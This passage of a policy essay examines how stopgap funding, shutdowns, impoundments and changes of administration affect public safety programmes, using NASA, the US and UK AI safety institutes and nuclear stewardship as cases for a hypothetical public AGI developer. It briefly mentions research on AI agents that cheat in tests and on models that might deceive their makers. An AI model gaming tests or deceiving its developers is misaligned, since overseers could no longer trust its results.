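There is good evidence that a decade of tight budgets reduced the staff, upgrades and spare time that NASA could have used to deal with a problem like the foam. The deadline plausibly affected the decision in October, but this is unproven. Nobody has shown that more money would have saved Columbia. Managers who didn't think foam was dangerous might have spent it on something else.

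### Artemis and Starliner

The shuttle retired in 2011, but similar concerns have come up in NASA's current programmes, including Artemis, its campaign to return astronauts to the Moon. When NASA hired SpaceX in 2021 to build a lander for the Artemis III mission, it aimed to land in 2024. According to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III*, the target has since slipped to 2028. In the summer of 2025, worried that China might reach the Moon first, NASA reopened the lander contract to encourage a second company, Blue Origin, to work faster.

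The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which had criticised the Kraft report in 1995, published its review of 2025 on 25 February 2026. It called the plan for Artemis III high risk because the mission combined too many firsts, including the first use of the lander and of new spacesuits. It also warned NASA not to let schedule pressure override sensible steps to reduce risk. The mission would have needed up to 15 refuellings in space, according to *NASA's own safety watchdog says moon landing plan is too risky* (2026).

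The panel was also worried about staffing and funding. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts are expected to reduce NASA's staff to the smallest number since 1960. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems*, the panel wanted the engineers who set and enforce technical standards to be independent of cost and schedule pressure. As with the shuttle, it was unclear how long the Artemis rocket and crew capsule would be in use. The Trump administration had proposed to stop using them after Artemis III, without settling what would carry later crews.

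Despite its other concerns, the panel had confidence in how NASA was handling the known risks of Artemis II, a flight around the Moon without a landing. When engineers found a problem with the helium flow in that mission's rocket, NASA gave up a March launch date and took the rocket back indoors for repairs.

Two days after the panel's report criticised its plan for Artemis, NASA announced that Artemis III would not attempt a landing and that Artemis IV would make the first one. The panel was not solely responsible for the change, since NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said that the agency was already making changes. ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans* says that the panel had been raising this concern since its 2023 report. The new plan spreads the risk over more flights, but the target for the landing is still 2028. If that year is as fixed as the Node 2 date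 was, the additional flight will use up some of the schedule margin.

The case of Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station, is closer to the October 2002 decision. Its thrusters failed on its first flight with a crew, in June 2024, and NASA brought it home without the crew. Isaacman did not present the findings of an investigation until February 2026, about 20 months after the launch, when NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. He said that NASA had "owned our mistakes" and begun to correct them. The panel recommended that NASA be required to declare mishaps and serious close calls promptly.

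## What do appropriations fights do to safety work?

The shuttle programme lost its money over a decade of tight budgets. An agency can also run short within weeks if Congress doesn't pass its appropriation or the White House withholds money that Congress has approved. Both happened repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. The documented results are mostly delays, extra costs and lost staff time, with much less evidence of accidents or injuries.

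### Working on last year's money

Congress has passed every regular appropriation on time in only four years since fiscal 1977, most recently fiscal 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service. When it misses the deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies, generally at the previous year's rate, until a full appropriation passes.

Under a continuing resolution, an agency can pay its staff, honour its contracts and continue the previous year's work. The standard terms forbid "new starts", meaning activities that had no funding in the previous year. They also forbid unusually fast spending early in the year if it would force Congress to approve a higher total later. The agency is generally supposed to do only the minimum needed to keep existing work going.

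These terms suit an agency whose work changes slowly. At a public AGI developer, a larger round of familiar tests would probably count as existing work, if the budget covered it. But a programme to study a danger nobody had noticed a year earlier might well count as a new start, and the safety team would have to wait to begin it.

Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, into a stopgap. In late November 2026, OMB sent Congress a list of the ones it wanted. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026) reports that the list included $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis programme, $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system, more than $20 billion for submarines, and money for military health. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) also mentions wildfire suppression. Protective work can therefore get an exception, but the White House has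 to ask for it. An AGI agency's safety team would compete for a place on that list with every other government programme, including its own agency's next model.

### A $400 million safety budget

Suppose a public AGI developer's safety budget is due to rise from $400 million to $600 million on 1 October (all figures in this example are invented). The old budget pays for 500 researchers, at $400,000 each including overheads, and $200 million of computing. The extra $200 million would pay for 200 more researchers and a new computing contract, which would cost $80 million and $120 million a year respectively.

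Congress passes a six-month stopgap instead. At the old rate, the safety team gets $200 million by the end of March rather than the $300 million it had expected. That exactly covers its existing staff and computing. It can legally hire, but only by cutting something else. If the new contract counts as a new start, the team can't sign it even if it finds the money.

On 1 April Congress passes the full $600 million. The team now has $400 million to spend in six months, twice the old rate. If recruitment and contract negotiations each take three months, the new researchers and the new computing both arrive on 1 July. The researchers cost only $20 million by the end of the fiscal year. The computing contract can still use its full $120 million, because federal law lets an agency pay for twelve months of services with money from the year in which the contract begins. That leaves $60 million meant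 for salaries. If the appropriation lasts only one year, the team has to commit that money to something else by 30 September or lose it.

If the stopgap lasts all year, the team gets $400 million, which is $200 million short, and it gets neither the researchers nor the contract. Its existing work also shrinks if costs rise. At 3% inflation, that work would cost another $12 million, about as much as 29 researchers. Congress funded the whole government with a full-year stopgap in fiscal 2025.

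| | Budget on time | Six-month stopgap | Full-year stopgap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money by 31 March | $300m | $200m | $200m |
| Money for the year | $600m | $600m | $400m |
| New researchers start | 1 October | 1 July | Not this year |
| Work from new researchers | 200 person-years | 50 person-years | None |
| New computing starts | 1 October | 1 July | Not this year |

In the middle case, the annual accounts would look healthy, since Congress appropriated every dollar and the agency might commit all of it. They wouldn't show that the new researchers had done only a quarter of the work planned for that year.

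How much this matters for safety depends on whether the stopgap also holds back the training of new models. If it does, the safety team may not fall behind. The team falls behind if training has an anomaly (an exception to the stopgap's limits) or can run on money left over from earlier years.

### What agencies report

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked six agencies in 2009 how stopgap funding had affected them. The agencies commonly reported hiring delays. The Bureau of Prisons said that waiting to award one prison construction contract had added about $5.4 million to its cost. The Veterans Health Administration estimated that a one-month stopgap cost it more than $1 million in lost productivity at its medical facilities.

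Two of the reported effects were more closely related to safety. The Food and Drug Administration said delays in hiring and training staff had affected its ability to conduct the planned number of inspections. The Bureau of Prisons said maintaining the ratio of officers to inmates was harder as the prison population grew.

In these examples, agencies did less safety work, but GAO didn't trace any injuries to the reductions. It also relied largely on what officials told it, and officials who want a bigger budget have a reason to blame their problems on late funding. Still, the hiring delays are easy to believe, because a manager who doesn't know next year's budget takes a risk by hiring.

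### An election and a late budget

The budget for fiscal year 2027 shows how an election can prolong this kind of delay. On 1 September 2026, the House cleared a stopgap that would keep the government open until 11 December, after the midterm elections (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). By 30 November, none of the 12 regular appropriations bills had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still in Dispute* (2026).

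Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, so they have a reason to delay the final spending bills until then. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that Senator Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wanted a short stopgap into the new year. This would give the new majority more say over the bills, although it would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. The White House also proposed waiting, until 31 March, which would put agencies on stopgap funding for exactly six months, as in the example above.

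In early December there was still no agreement. Some Democrats wanted any stopgap to restrict spending on the war with Iran, though most of the agencies waiting for money had nothing to do with the war. A safety team's budget can therefore be late even when nobody in Congress objects to it.

Studies of political budget cycles could miss the effect of a delay, because a budget that arrives six months late may have the same annual total as one that arrives on time.

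### Who goes home in a shutdown

If Congress passes neither an appropriation nor a stopgap, the agency has to shut down much of its work. The Antideficiency Act generally prevents officials from spending money that Congress hasn't provided. In a shutdown, an agency's staff fall into three groups:

- Furloughed staff stop working and go home without pay. They can't volunteer to carry on.
- Excepted staff keep working, usually without pay until the shutdown ends, because their work protects human life or property.
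- Exempt staff keep working and get paid, because their salaries come from money that hasn't run out, such as fees or an appropriation that lasts several years.

A 2019 law promises federal employees back pay. It doesn't promise anything to contractors' employees.

The exception for life and property covers regular government work only if stopping it would "imminently threaten" someone's life or property. At a public AGI developer, the people who monitor a running model or guard its weights would probably keep working through a shutdown, but an alignment researcher whose results might prevent an accident in five years would almost certainly be furloughed. Most long-term safety work would stop, even if it would prevent far more harm than the urgent work that continues.

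The shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November. On 20 October the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, furloughed about 1,400 of its federal staff and kept fewer than 400. This was its first furlough of federal staff in a shutdown since its creation in 2000. Contractors run its laboratories and factories, and most of their employees kept working, paid from earlier appropriations. Much of the hazardous work therefore continued without some of the federal staff who oversee the contractors.

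A contractor-run AGI laboratory could end up in the same position. If the contractor had money left over and the government's safety officials did not, training would continue with fewer people checking it.

NASA furloughed more than 15,000 of its roughly 18,000 employees in the same shutdown, but people preparing the Artemis II flight kept working. NASA had good safety reasons not to abandon a spacecraft halfway through preparing it for a crew. Artemis II was also the agency's most prominent mission, and NASA's less visible research had no such protection.

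The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handled a staff shortage differently. Air traffic controllers had to work without pay, and as more of them stayed away, the government ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports. The cuts reached 6% before the government lifted them. Travellers had their flights cancelled, but the remaining controllers had less traffic to handle. An AGI developer could similarly slow or stop training when too few safety staff were at work. That rule would be sensible, but a sponsor worried about a foreign rival might not allow it.

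There is no public evidence that the furloughs at the NNSA or NASA caused an accident. Lost research time is easier to calculate. In the example above, the agency would lose about 59 person-years of work if it furloughed all 500 researchers for 43 days. With back pay, it would still spend about $24 million on that lost time.

Two more shutdowns followed in 2026. Trapnell reports that the first began in January and ended on 3 February, when Congress funded everything except the Department of Homeland Security for the rest of the fiscal year. In the second, that department, which includes FEMA, had no appropriation from 14 February to 30 April.

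### When the White House withholds the money

An appropriation doesn't guarantee that a safety team will get the money. President Trump began his second term with orders to align past and future spending with his priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025). A later order required agencies to review certain contracts and grants to reduce spending or reallocate the money.

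The main limit on this is the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which Congress passed after President Nixon repeatedly refused to spend money on programmes he disliked. Under the Act, a rescission, or cancellation, should work like this:

1. The president asks Congress to rescind the money and can freeze it for 45 days while Congress is in continuous session.
2. If Congress passes a law agreeing to the request, the money is gone. It approved about $9 billion of rescissions this way in 2025.
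3. If Congress does nothing, the agency must be free to spend the money when the 45 days end.

The dispute is about pocket rescissions, which are requests to cancel funding made so late in the year that the money may expire before Congress acts. On 25 September 2026, Trump announced that he was cancelling $810 million from 11 accounts, five days before the money expired. The House was not due back until November. Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains that this reverses the usual default, because the money now lapses if Congress does nothing. Cato thought the spending was wasteful but objected to the president cancelling it alone.

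The administration argues that a request to cancel money can effectively cancel it if made within 45 days of the fiscal year's end. GAO disagrees, concluding in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that a president may withhold money only temporarily, and never past its expiry date, unless Congress agrees to cancel it. GAO based this on the Act's wording and history, Supreme Court precedent and Congress's constitutional power over spending.

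The courts have not settled whether pocket rescissions are legal. In 2025 Trump used one to block $4.9 billion of foreign aid. Judge Amir Ali, in a lower court, ruled that the administration had discretion over how to spend the disputed money, but not over whether to spend it, according to SCOTUSblog. The Supreme Court then let the administration keep the money frozen. The justices thought the government had made a strong enough case that the Act prevented private groups from bringing the suit, which CBS News quotes them calling a "preliminary view". They did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal. Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending approved by Congress* (2026) reports that the president's authority over foreign affairs also weighed heavily in the decision.

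The 2026 cuts affect domestic programmes, so that argument is weaker. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026) describes lawsuits by a group of states, education grant recipients and housing organisations. *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (Hood-Nuño, 2026) reports that Judge Jia Cobb suspended the 30 September deadline for nearly $56 million of grants in the housing case. Cobb did not decide whether the cancellation was legal, and a final ruling was still pending at the end of November.

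By then, agencies in North Carolina had cut staff, opening hours and services because of funding delays, according to Public Radio East's *NC housing counseling programs face funding cuts in federal grant dispute* (2026). A safety laboratory could likewise win its case after its researchers had taken other jobs.

Other plaintiffs have done better. Lieberman (2026) reported in *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* that judges ruled against the administration in September 2026 over withheld education research money. In August the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a $20 billion clean-energy programme whose grants the Environmental Protection Agency had terminated. AP (2026) reported that six of the ten judges thought the agency had probably broken the law.

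Congress had already repealed part of the law behind that programme and rescinded the money not yet legally committed to recipients. The risk of rescission gives a safety team a strong reason to sign its contracts early. But a team on stopgap funding often can't, so a late appropriation also leaves more of its money open to rescission.

### Who enforces the law

The comptroller general, who heads GAO, can sue to release withheld money. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration Violated Spending Laws* (2026) reports that GAO has found that the Trump administration's budget office violated the Impoundment Control Act 12 times. One GAO decision concerned money for FEMA, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Trump Administration Violated the Impoundment Control Act by Withholding Funding, GAO Reports*. As of November, however, GAO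 had not sued over any of the violations, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To 'Ram Through' His Ally As Head of GAO During Lame Duck* (2026).

GAO may become less likely to sue over withheld safety money if the Senate confirms Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee for comptroller general, to a 15-year term. The comptroller general has the clearest right to sue, and Ueland is a senior official at OMB, the office that withheld the money. A Senate committee voted 8–7 on 1 December to advance his nomination. Ueland promised to resist interference, but would not say whether the administration had broken the law. He said he had deliberately avoided reading GAO's reports so as not to prejudge them.

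### What yearly review can do for safety

Annual budgets also have advantages for safety. An agency that must ask for money every year has to explain how it spent the previous year's. In November 2026, after a technical failure stopped flights across the country, the transport secretary asked for $50.1 billion to overhaul air traffic control. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that senior members of both parties wanted a detailed briefing on the cause before approving it. They were right to ask, because a new system might not fix a problem that nobody had diagnosed. An alignment programme that had produced nothing for several years should face similar questions, and guaranteed funding might let it avoid them.

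Legislators also protect programmes that a president wants to cut. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested $18.8 billion for NASA, about a quarter less than the year before, and Congress provided about $24.4 billion. Congress kept funding the education programmes for migrant families that Trump later targeted in the pocket rescission. In the shuttle years, Congress added some money for building repairs after OMB had refused the whole request.

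Even a stopgap can help a programme facing a cut. House Republicans proposed reducing the tax agency's budget from $11.2 billion to $10.2 billion for fiscal 2027. According to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026), the September stopgap kept the agency at its current rate. It also temporarily protected money from a 2022 law that Republicans had already cut several times. If a president wanted to halve the $400 million safety budget in the example, a year of stopgaps would keep it at $400 million.

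Annual spending laws can also limit how an agency spends its money. In October 2026 a federal court halted a reorganisation of the Department of Agriculture because it broke such limits. National Law Review's *District Court Stays Planned USDA Reorganization* (2026) explains that the department's appropriation restricted "reprogramming", or using money within an account for something Congress hadn't intended. The restrictions covered closing agricultural research laboratories and cutting staff by 10% or more. Similar wording could stop a public AGI developer from quietly dissolving its alignment team, though Congress would have to renew it in later budgets.

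These benefits depend on legislators knowing what to look for. Congress reviewed the shuttle's budget every year before Challenger and still missed the danger in the booster joints. An AGI developer's safety problems would be at least as technical, and some of the evidence would probably be secret. A yearly hearing would be more useful if the safety team could give legislators its own assessment, including the budget it requested before the agency's leaders and OMB changed it.

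## What survives a change of administration?

A late budget delays work that Congress still wants done, but a new administration may not want the work at all and can end some programmes in a day. Britain and the United States set up the first two government AI safety institutes in November 2023. Both countries have since changed their governing party. Both institutes still exist, though the American one has lost much of its public role.

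### An order revoked and an institute kept

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, covered any company training a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). These companies had to tell the government about their training plans and precautions and share their safety-test results, as Hastings-Woodhouse explains, but the order did not specify which tests to run.

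The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty rested on an executive order, so the next president could end it without a vote in Congress.

The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the order. The Commerce Department had placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it started with $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024 and left in February 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. These agreements were voluntary and could continue without the order.

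### Two new names

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, published by the engineering society ASME, quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department promised that the old standards would no longer limit innovators, though companies had never been legally required to follow them.

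The mission became narrower. Under Biden, the institute covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Its current mandate, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also assesses foreign models and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

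The word "demonstrable" could be a problem for long-term safety investment, since nobody can yet demonstrate a danger that only a future model would pose. The staff have still kept some of this work going, for example by publishing research on AI agents that cheat in tests, which is one warning sign that alignment may be hard. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher who became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, still held that job in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

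CAISI was renamed for the second time in September 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence". Its mandate is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), also uses the new term.

### The changes that came without a new name

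The centre lost more when two directors left between April and July 2026 than when its name changed. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with that company. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre in the meantime. In November it still had no permanent head.

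In May officials told the centre to take down an announcement that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June they told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued inside the government.

The halt was only partial. NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the new order. By mid-November, NIST had also published the centre's guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. But the public can no longer count on the government to report what it finds in American models before their release, which was the most useful information the centre could give outsiders.

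The centre also had little influence over the government's own decisions. In 2026 the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the Anthropic models days before they went offline, but that the decision resulted from a contest among people close to the president. No official or company is legally required to act on the centre's results.

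The centre's reporting line also changed. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior staff would answer to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), anonymous former officials described only a request to report informally. Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

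Being closer to the president also exposed the staff to White House turnover. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Trump had replaced Cairncross within weeks. These changes all happened during a single presidency. A public AGI developer's safety team could therefore keep its name, budget and staff through an election, then lose much of its influence a year later.

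### A budget that stood still

AP gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, the same as when it started. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. After inflation, the regular appropriation has shrunk slightly, while the centre's list of duties has grown. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks in Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

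Members of both parties have tried to strengthen the centre's position. On 25 June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, had drafted a broader bill with $100 million for the centre. Under either bill, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

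### Britain's institute after Labour won

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched Britain's AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. It was part of a government department and had no statute of its own, so ministers could have closed it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and added a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office. He also said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, whom the Conservatives had appointed, stayed on and argued that security had been its focus from the start.

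The later record supports what the minister and the chair said, though both have an obvious interest in saying it. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their 2026 models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Neither institute can order a company to do anything, so the British one's greater influence must come from something else, such as its money, its staff or ministers' willingness to listen.

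The British institute has far more money than the American centre. AP puts its budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer puts its funding at almost six times as much and its staff at more than three times as many. The funding ratios differ because AP leaves out the loan. Both imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year, roughly what IFP thinks the American centre needs.

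### Constellation and the jobs that outlived it

Constellation, NASA's plan to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020, shows what can happen to a large technical programme when more money is at stake. It grew out of a speech by President George W. Bush in January 2004 and included two rockets, a lander and a crew capsule called Orion. In 2009 President Obama asked a committee to review it. The committee's chair, Norman Augustine, had warned in 1990 that NASA was attempting too much. The committee concluded that human space flight was on "an unsustainable trajectory" and thought that exploring beyond Earth's orbit would take about $3 billion a year more than NASA expected to get.

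On 1 February 2010 Obama proposed cancelling NASA's Constellation programme on the grounds that it was over budget, behind schedule and lacking in innovation. NASA had spent about $9 billion on it, and Obama proposed another $2.5 billion to close it down.

Two months earlier, Congress had written into NASA's appropriation that the agency couldn't end Constellation or start a replacement without permission in a later appropriation. In October 2010 Congress accepted the end of the programme in a new authorization law, but it then failed to pass a budget, and each stopgap funding law kept the ban in force. In January 2011 NASA's inspector general warned that by the end of February the agency would have spent up to $215 million on work it would otherwise have considered cancelling or cutting back. Congress lifted the ban that April.

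The authorization law also required NASA to keep developing a crew capsule and to build a large new rocket, the Space Launch System, using existing contracts, workers and designs where it could. The Orion capsule survived, and companies that had built parts for the shuttle and Constellation kept much of their work. The capsule and the rocket are now part of Artemis, which has lasted from Trump's first term through Biden's and into Trump's second.

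Congress protected NASA's contracts and jobs more reliably than it protected the original plan. That protection can be expensive. In 2022 NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost $4.1 billion, and called this unsustainable. If Congress protected a public AGI developer the same way, the data centres and their suppliers would probably be more likely to survive than the alignment team.

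### Edinburgh's supercomputer

In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an £800 million exascale computer, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour dropped the project, along with £500 million for computing power for AI research. Ministers said their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building to house the machine.

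In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The money came with the 2025 Spending Review, so the revived project, unlike the first, had a place in a multi-year plan. The change of government delayed the project by the ten months between cancellation and revival, and probably longer, because suppliers and staff can't restart at once.

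The same ministers kept the AI Safety Institute, which was far cheaper. Cutting a small programme saves little, and this may have protected the institute as much as any belief in its work. A public AGI developer would not have this protection, because its computing alone would cost billions.

### A nuclear programme that suited both sides

America's nuclear stockpile stewardship programme has lasted through every administration since Bill Clinton's. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Congress then told the Energy Department to find other ways to keep the weapons safe and reliable, using computer simulations, laboratory experiments and inspections of ageing parts. The directors of the three weapons laboratories send the president and Congress an assessment of the stockpile every year.

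Like alignment research, this work is technical, slow and mostly invisible to voters. One of its main machines, the National Ignition Facility in California, uses lasers to study nuclear fusion. It opened in 2009, years late and at about three times its original cost. In December 2022 it achieved its central goal of producing more energy from fusion than its lasers had delivered to the target. By then the project had needed support from five presidents.

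The programme had a basis in statute, and its laboratories employ thousands of people in New Mexico and California, whose senators have defended the laboratories for decades. Supporters of arms control could also accept the spending because it made new nuclear tests unnecessary, and supporters of a strong arsenal could accept the end of testing because the programme would keep the weapons working. When the Senate rejected a nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, the programme continued because both groups still needed it.

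AI safety could attract a similar coalition if people who want to win a race against China and people who fear losing control of AI wanted the same tests. Tests for cyberattacks and stolen weights suit both groups fairly well. Research on whether a future model might deceive its makers is harder for them to agree on, because a sponsor who doesn't believe in the danger gains nothing from it.

### When experienced people leave

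A programme can formally survive a change of administration but lose the people who understand it. *Vacant Offices* (Anne Joseph O'Connell, 2009) reports that top federal jobs requiring Senate approval lacked a confirmed holder about 15% to 25% of the time between 1977 and 2005. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Christopher Piper and David Lewis, 2023) gives a higher range of 20% to 35%. It uses Trump's unexpected victory in 2016 to help separate the effect of vacancies from other causes, and concludes that vacancies tend to harm performance. Its evidence comes from one unusual administration, so the effect may be smaller under others.

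A confirmed appointee doesn't always run a programme better than a career official. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), Lewis compared the grades that George W. Bush's budget office gave to federal programmes. Programmes run by political appointees scored lower than those run by career officials, even after allowing for differences between the programmes. Career officials' longer tenure and previous experience in the same bureau explained part of the gap. The result is more believable because the White House had little reason to mark down its own appointees.

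Researchers disagree about how far elections drive out career staff. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, used federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011 and found that departures of senior career officials rose after presidential elections, especially at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), by Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found no such rise across the civil service as a whole. Both results can be right, because senior officials are few and closer to politics. For a safety team, the loss of senior officials could matter more than overall turnover.

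Spenkuch and colleagues also studied officials who stay, following the same procurement officers through changes of president and comparing the contracts they oversaw. When an officer's party was out of power, cost overruns were about 8% higher than the average overrun. This is a modest effect: if the average contract ran 10% over budget, these contracts would run 10.8% over. Spenkuch and colleagues suggest that these officers were less motivated. Lower motivation would be harder to see in alignment research than in a contract's final bill.

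Some of the strongest evidence about replacing staff comes from Brazilian schools. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so later differences are probably due to the change of party. Towns that changed party replaced more school staff, and their pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. In the same towns, scores didn't fall at schools the mayor didn't control.

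A frontier AI team may depend more than a primary school does on a few people who are hard to replace. The American government has also lost specialists much faster than these studies would suggest. *Science* reported in January 2026 that more than 10,000 federal employees with doctorates in science, engineering or health left in 2025, about 14% of those employed at the end of 2024. Retirement and resignation were the most common reasons at most agencies.

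### What the surviving programmes had in common

| Programme | Own statute | Many local jobs or large contracts | Support in both main parties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110's reporting rules | No | No | No | Ended on the first day |
| US AI Safety Institute | No | No | Some | Continued with less influence |
| UK AI Safety Institute | No | No | Yes | Continued with its work largely intact |
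| Constellation | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Congress | Ended, but its capsule survived |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | No | Some | Yes | Stopped, then restarted |
| Stockpile stewardship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continued |

Programmes backed by a statute took longer to cancel, but a statute did not guarantee survival. The British institute, which had no statute, fared better than Constellation, which had one. For a body such as CAISI, a statute would mainly stop a president from closing it by order. It would do less to stop the White House from appointing a weak director or ignoring the results, unless the law also required publication.

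Support in both parties fits these cases better. Labour and the Conservatives largely agreed about the British institute, while Executive Order 14110 had become a campaign issue. The American institute was in between. It had defenders in both parties and among the companies whose models it tested, including OpenAI, but the second president it operated under had campaigned against the order associated with it.

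Six cases that weren't chosen at random can't show what usually survives a change of administration. A much larger study, *After Enactment* (2010) by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end or shrink when the parties' strength in Congress had changed a lot since the programme began. A statute didn't guarantee a programme's survival, because a different Congress could amend it. Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that political turnover was a major cause.

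A safety programme that would probably survive one change of administration is less likely to survive several. If its chance of surviving each change were 80%, an invented figure, its chance of surviving three would be about 51%.

A defence purpose seems to help a programme survive, since presidents of both parties want working weapons, but it can also change who sees the results. The new order of June 2026 gave security officials more say over AI testing just as the centre's public assessments stopped. A safety team that moved into a defence agency might get steadier funding, but outside researchers might no longer be able to check its work.

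Published research can outlast the organisation that produced it. The American institute began publishing its test methods and research in 2024. A later president can take them offline, but companies and foreign institutes will already have copies.

### When a new government improves things

Changes of administration can also be good for safety. Augustine's committee had strong reasons to think Constellation couldn't succeed on its budget, and a president who hadn't launched the programme found it easier to admit this. A new sponsor might likewise stop an AGI project whose safety case had failed, when the previous sponsor was too committed to the project to stop it.

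A new government can also start long-term work. In July 2025, a year after Labour took office, Britain's institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research whose backers include Anthropic and the Canadian government. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system that lets the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This restored some of the early access that the government lost when Trump revoked Biden's order.

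The next change comes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Voters who worry about data centres may care more about electricity bills than alignment, but politicians have rarely had better reason to expect credit for AI safety. House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November.

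More support for testing may not mean more support for CAISSI. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would require reviews of the most powerful models before release. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would give their models to the National Security Agency and would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

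## Does NASA's experience carry over to AGI, and do private developers do better?

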